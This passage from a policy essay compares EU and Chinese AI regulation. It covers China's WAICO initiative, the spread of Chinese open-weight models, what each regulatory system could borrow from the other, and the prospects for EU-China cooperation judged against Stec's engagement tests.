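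A message of sovereignty may appeal to governments that resent pressure from Brussels or Washington, but it is a poor way to export rules because it implies that each government should choose its own.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could change this. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. SESEC counted 37 members after later signings: 16 in Asia (where it includes Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. One of the European members is Serbia, an EU candidate that would have to apply the AI Act if it joined the EU.

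Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's tasks under the agreement include matching members' needs with suppliers, training people, and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Officials who learn to regulate AI on Chinese courses may well take Chinese methods home, and this could influence their countries' laws more than any declaration.

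The organisation is still at an early stage, and three countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it. Magliveras warns that the low threshold could leave WAICO with only three working members, two of which would make a quorum.

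The agreement also does not commit members to Chinese law. Decisions need consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own interests. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

### Chinese models without Chinese rules

China's products have spread faster than its rules. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Some American companies use them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. In 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

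A company does not adopt Chinese regulation by downloading a Chinese model. If it runs the model in Ohio for customers in Ohio, it does not have to file anything with the CAC. Chinese rules could still affect how the model behaves, for instance if its developer trained it to avoid certain political subjects, though a user with the weights can retrain it. If the developer places the model on the EU market, the AI Act applies there, so Chinese exports can extend the reach of European rules.

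Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese exports might produce a "Beijing effect", but generally a weak one, because companies often already make separate products for China and so have no reason to apply its rules elsewhere. Exports may matter more if customers come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Crum expects users to switch models fairly easily, but this probably depends on how much a company has built around a particular model. China would influence even a dependent company mainly through its supplier's choices, and only indirectly through Chinese law.

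### What would count as adoption

A company that keeps EU safeguards in a country that does not require them would be evidence of a de facto Brussels effect. For example, a maker of hiring software might give customers in Brazil the same risk controls and records as customers in Germany after December 2027. If it removes them outside Europe, Crum is right about divisible products. South Korea is an early test of the de jure effect. Its grace period could end in January 2027, and real penalties or a new list of banned uses would bring its law closer to the EU's. Counts of downloads, signatories or companies that mention a law will not settle who is shaping the rules.

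The clearest sign of Chinese influence would be a WAICO member requiring companies to register chatbots and pass a security review before launch, especially if the requirement depended on a service's power to influence public opinion, as it does in China. A technical standard that WAICO approved and several members then wrote into their laws or public contracts would also count. If members take the training and the cheap models but keep writing their own laws, China will have gained customers and goodwill without exporting its regulatory system.

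## What the EU and China could learn from each other, and whether they can cooperate

China has modelled many of its laws on European ones, and the EU could copy Chinese rules too, without any agreement between them. Cooperation is harder because both governments have to agree to it and then keep their word. Each may therefore have good ideas for the other even if they can barely work together.

### What the EU could borrow

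The most obvious thing the EU could learn from China is speed. In the ISDP interview, Tom Abram credits China with tackling concrete problems early, ideally before they spread, while the EU until recently concentrated on systemic and long-term risks. A general law can also miss a new product. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, testers found that it had security flaws and was highly vulnerable to manipulation. But R1 was below the size at which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk", as Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out in di Carlo's volume. China's heaviest duties depend on a service's influence over the public, so they could still apply to a small model with a large audience.

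The EU cannot copy China's procedure, in which agencies write most of the rules, because EU laws need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Still, the difference in pace is smaller than it looks, and the EU can evidently pass a narrow rule quickly when its governments want one. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as Gómez-Hernández and García García note in *Anti-scale regulations*, and it was law by July 2026, including its ban on sexual deepfakes. China published its draft rules on companion chatbots in 2025 and brought them into force, also in July 2026.

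The algorithm registry would have to change more to work in the EU. Abram thinks it could inspire European policymakers, though not in the same form, because the legal systems differ. The CAC keeps four main lists of algorithms and models, which help it monitor a large and fast-changing industry. The AI Office could use a similar list of the chatbots on the European market, and the AI Act already has a registration system for high-risk uses. But China requires filing for services that can sway public opinion, and that criterion would not work in Europe. If European officials had to decide which services meet it, and then approve them before launch, they would in effect be licensing speech, and companies would probably challenge them in court. The EU could avoid this with a registry that gives officials no power to refuse a service.

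Technical knowledge inside the regulator is easier to transfer, since it takes money and time but no change in the law. Global Institute for Tomorrow's *What China and Europe reveal about the future of AI regulation*, a write-up of a panel discussion in Shenzhen, credits China with drawing on universities and industry when it makes policy and with bringing many technically trained graduates into public institutions. It gives no figures, so it is weak evidence. Arcesati says more specifically that European institutions know too little about China. She advises the AI Office and national regulators to study advanced Chinese models and to talk to companies such as DeepSeek.

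In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, recommended in *What can the EU learn from China's generative AI regulation* that the EU adopt two requirements from the measures China had proposed that April. Developers would need consent to train models on copyrighted works or on personal data. Shrishak objected that the EU's draft required only a summary of the copyrighted training data, which left it to authors to sue, and that it added nothing to the GDPR on personal data.

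The complaint about copyright still applies, because the final Act does not generally require authors' consent either. The EU could adopt a consent rule, since it gives rights to individuals and does not require censorship. But Shrishak relied on the wording of a draft, and such a rule protects authors only if they can enforce it.

Shrishak also wanted outsiders to assess generative AI before its release, and criticised the EU for relying on developers to assess themselves. China reviews chatbots before launch, but Shrishak warned that chatbots following China's version of truth would describe the oppression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as "combating separatism, extremism, and terrorism". Europe could adopt pre-release reviews only if independent testers checked for dangers and did not police political opinions.

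### What China could borrow

Chinese companies would benefit from clearer law. Abram calls the current rules fragmented and incremental, and some Chinese experts want a single AI law to put them in order. China's government announced in 2023 that it would draft one, though in July 2026 Abram thought its adoption might still take some time. This European idea could work in China, which often regulates piece by piece and consolidates later, as it has with commercial space activities. But a single law would be of limited help to companies if officials could still interpret vague terms as they liked.

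Independent review would deal with that problem, but it would be much harder for China to adopt. A company that the Commission fines over its model can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Abram describes the contrast as "rule of law" versus "rule by law", meaning that the EU mainly protects citizens from state abuses, while China gives the state legal power to protect the social and political order. A court that could overrule the CAC on a politically sensitive chatbot would undermine that purpose.

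Technical audits have a better chance. In a paper in di Carlo's volume, the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing, recommends independent audits for platforms that operate across borders and wants security assessments to use "objective, evidence-based criteria". If China applied this advice at home, accredited auditors could test chatbots for the CAC's security assessment, and companies would at least learn which test they had failed.

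The EU's limits on the state's own use of AI are the rules China is least likely to adopt, because they would restrict the Communist Party itself. The AI Act bans social scoring and restricts facial recognition in public spaces. The Party uses AI for surveillance and to control ethnic minorities, and some leading Chinese AI firms work closely with the police, according to MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a 2023 report on joint research. Arcesati thinks the EU was right to reject practices that endanger human rights, but writes that European misconceptions about Chinese surveillance helped bring about the ban on social scoring.

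### Stec's tests for cooperation

Stec advises that engagement with Beijing should be safe, smart and selective. His advice is general, but it can be applied to AI.

Stec warns that Beijing has used diplomatic meetings to erode EU unity, manipulate the narrative around them, and make countries delay assertive measures until the meetings are over. A government should therefore assess the risks and drawbacks of a meeting beforehand, carry on with the measures it had planned, explain its aim before the meeting and right after it, and keep to the EU's common line.

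For Stec, smart engagement has a clear purpose that serves long-term European and national interests. A government may want to reach an agreement, but it may also want to deter Beijing from something, share information or test Beijing's reaction. Stec also wants ministries to coordinate with each other, with the EU and with trusted partners. He wants them to consult businesses, academics and civil society too, because these groups have their own ties with China in areas such as standards and science.

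Stec would make selective engagement conditional on concrete, time-bound benchmarks that outsiders can verify, and would have Beijing state its commitments publicly where possible. He would divide agreements into separate parts, with "snap-back" clauses that let Europe scale back or suspend cooperation if Beijing underdelivers. Continuing a project would depend on meeting milestones, which would also link progress on the EU's priorities to progress on China's.

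Disappointment with Italy's vague Belt and Road memorandum and with the 2021 agreement on regional food and drink names, which is still hard to enforce in Chinese courts, helps to explain this caution. EEAS's *EU Delegation to China hosts second conference on EU-China relations in Beijing* (2026) records that legal issues around these names were again on the agenda that year. A benchmark that tested whether a cheesemaker could sue an imitator in a Chinese court would have been better than one that counted protected names, which would have missed the enforcement problem.

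### The Franco-Chinese statement on AI

Stec lists the May 2024 statement by France and China on AI governance but does not apply his own tests to it, so the judgements that follow are not his.

The statement is fairly safe, since agreeing on a principle such as "AI for the common good" transfers no technology. The risk is political, because a separate French text could help Beijing present Europe as divided. Arcesati notes that the Commission has emphasised cooperation with democracies and contrasted it with authoritarian approaches to AI.

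It may also have been smart. France hosted an international AI summit in February 2025 and had good reason to want China there. China attended, and both China and the EU signed the closing statement. France's special envoy for AI then went to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. This suggests a useful channel, though China had already attended the British summit in 2023 and might have come to Paris anyway.

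The statement seems weakest on selectivity. Abram recalls labour as one of its important topics, but neither he nor Stec mentions a deadline, a measurable target or a way to suspend it. Nobody could verify whether a government had served "the common good". France and China might have met the selectivity test if each had promised to publish within a year what its regulators had learned about companion chatbots and children, and if they had agreed to further exchanges only if both kept that promise.

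### The digital dialogue

The EU's own channel to Beijing has achieved little on AI. The High-level Digital Dialogue first met in September 2020, when China promised fair market conditions and better protection of intellectual property. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing chaired a second meeting in Beijing in 2023. The European Commission says that the two sides exchanged views on AI, and that it presented the draft AI Act and stressed ethics and human rights. Gómez-Hernández and García García see this meeting as colder than the first, with the differences over AI now in the open.

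At their 2023 meeting, the EU and China agreed to resume technical talks on information technology, which had not taken place since 2020, and welcomed an action plan on the safety of products sold online. Under the plan, the Commission and Chinese customs would rapidly exchange information on unsafe products, hold regular workshops and train online sellers in EU safety rules. This kind of narrow arrangement does well on Stec's tests because officials can check whether the information arrives, but the meeting produced nothing similar for AI.

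The next round was due in Beijing on 23 June 2026. The Financial Times reported that China cancelled it at short notice, along with a meeting involving the senior EU diplomat Olof Skoog. Dey relayed the report for Reuters but could not verify it. China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were "maintaining communication on relevant dialogues". Il Sole 24 Ore's *China-EU crisis* reported that Brussels said the meetings were being rescheduled, but no later round is known to have happened by early December 2026.

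Trade is the likely reason the digital dialogue was cancelled. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China dialogue on digital issues postponed* places the cancellation just before EU leaders were to discuss new measures against Chinese imports. But other talks went ahead. On 23 June itself, the two sides held their environment dialogue in Brussels (European Commission, *EU & China step up dialogue on biodiversity protection and finance*, 2026). Within a week they had agreed on a trade and investment mechanism with four working groups (Ng, *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, 2026). Their trade chiefs met again in Beijing in October (Chu and Yin, *China, EU ramp up engagement as trade chiefs meet in Beijing*, 2026).

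The cancellation points to a problem with Stec's third test, which would link progress on European priorities to progress on Chinese ones. If AI is part of a wider bargain, a dispute over car exports can stop the AI talks too. A suspension clause for AI would be safer if it depended only on what the two sides did about AI.

### Expert talks or mutual recognition

In di Carlo's volume, CCG and Arcesati disagree about how ambitious governments should be. CCG uses the Chinese-owned video app TikTok as its main case and argues that governments apply their rules unevenly to companies from different countries. It wants governments to recognise each other's data-protection systems where the safeguards are equally good, even if the laws differ. It also proposes that auditors test what algorithms do without seeing the source code, and that a Global Digital Cooperation Council, perhaps under the UN,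 mediate disputes and align standards.

CCG's complaint about nationality is one-sided. CCG cites the Commission's preliminary finding of October 2025 that TikTok had broken transparency rules, but the press release in its footnote also names Meta, an American company. The paper also does not discuss how Chinese authorities kept ChatGPT out of China. Mutual recognition would require more trust than the two sides have, because the EU would have to accept a Chinese regulator's certificate in place of its own check.

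Arcesati doesn't think major agreements between governments are achievable and would build on existing talks among scientists and policy experts, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These talks rarely influence policy, so she wants political leaders to back them publicly. She would limit cooperation to subjects that reveal little about sensitive technology, including emergency preparedness, funding for safety research, frameworks for testing models, and measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. She sees much less room for cooperation against cyberattacks, since several EU countries have attributed attacks to the Chinese government.

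The Chinese side has shown signs of interest. A non-binding Chinese standard from September 2025 lists the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI. Arcesati takes this and recent leadership statements as signs that the Party may be looking beyond censorship to a wider set of dangers.

The choice of partners matters as much as the choice of subjects. MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers that researchers in Europe and China co-wrote between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 16,386 involved a Chinese institution that the military controlled or had close ties with. Many of these collaborations were harmless, for instance in medicine. But in 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote-sensing images, a capability that automated targeting systems need.

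Arcesati's plan comes closer than CCG's to meeting Stec's tests, especially on safety. It is weaker on selectivity, because a conversation among experts has no benchmark that it could fail to meet. Arcesati and Stec both work in MERICS's Brussels office, so the similarity between their views is not independent support for either.

### How much cooperation is realistic

Abram proposes making AI governance a regular area of cooperation, as climate change has traditionally been. He argues that disinformation, cyberattacks and other misuse of AI cross borders, that Beijing has shown interest in the AI Act, and that targeted work on safety need not be naive. He has also taken part in dialogues on military AI, where he saw real opportunities for convergence.

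Writing for a Chinese state outlet, 王 (2026) reports in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* that European and Chinese advisers said much the same at a round table in Hangzhou in September 2026. Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese business representative, said that no country could manage the risks alone. This is true, and the shared danger gives governments a reason to talk, but it does not guarantee that they will keep their promises. The advisers also cannot bind their governments.

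In November 2023, Anu Bradford told Pitchers, in *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety*, that the geopolitical situation was "not very conducive to deep, meaningful cooperation". She found it hard to imagine the EU and the United States agreeing with China on substantive rules. Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, wanted democracies to align with each other first.

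Gómez-Hernández and García García give three reasons for doubt: AI strengthens the Chinese state's control over its citizens, China exports its ideas of governance along with its AI systems, and European AI companies are far behind Chinese ones. If the world splits into technological blocs, they expect Europe to stay on the American side.

These are strong arguments against a common rulebook, but they do not rule out the small exchanges that Arcesati proposes. The argument about blocs has also weakened. In September 2026, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the US wanted to talk to China about AI, so Europe would hardly be breaking with the US by doing the same.

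Labelling is probably the best place to start cooperating, because the two sets of rules are already close there. Engineers could test whether European software detects the hidden marks in Chinese AI-generated images, and whether Chinese software detects the marks in European ones, then publish the failure rates and set a date for reducing them. The work would reveal few secrets, outsiders could repeat the measurements, and either side could stop if the other did not do its part. It would not resolve the disagreements over censorship and surveillance.
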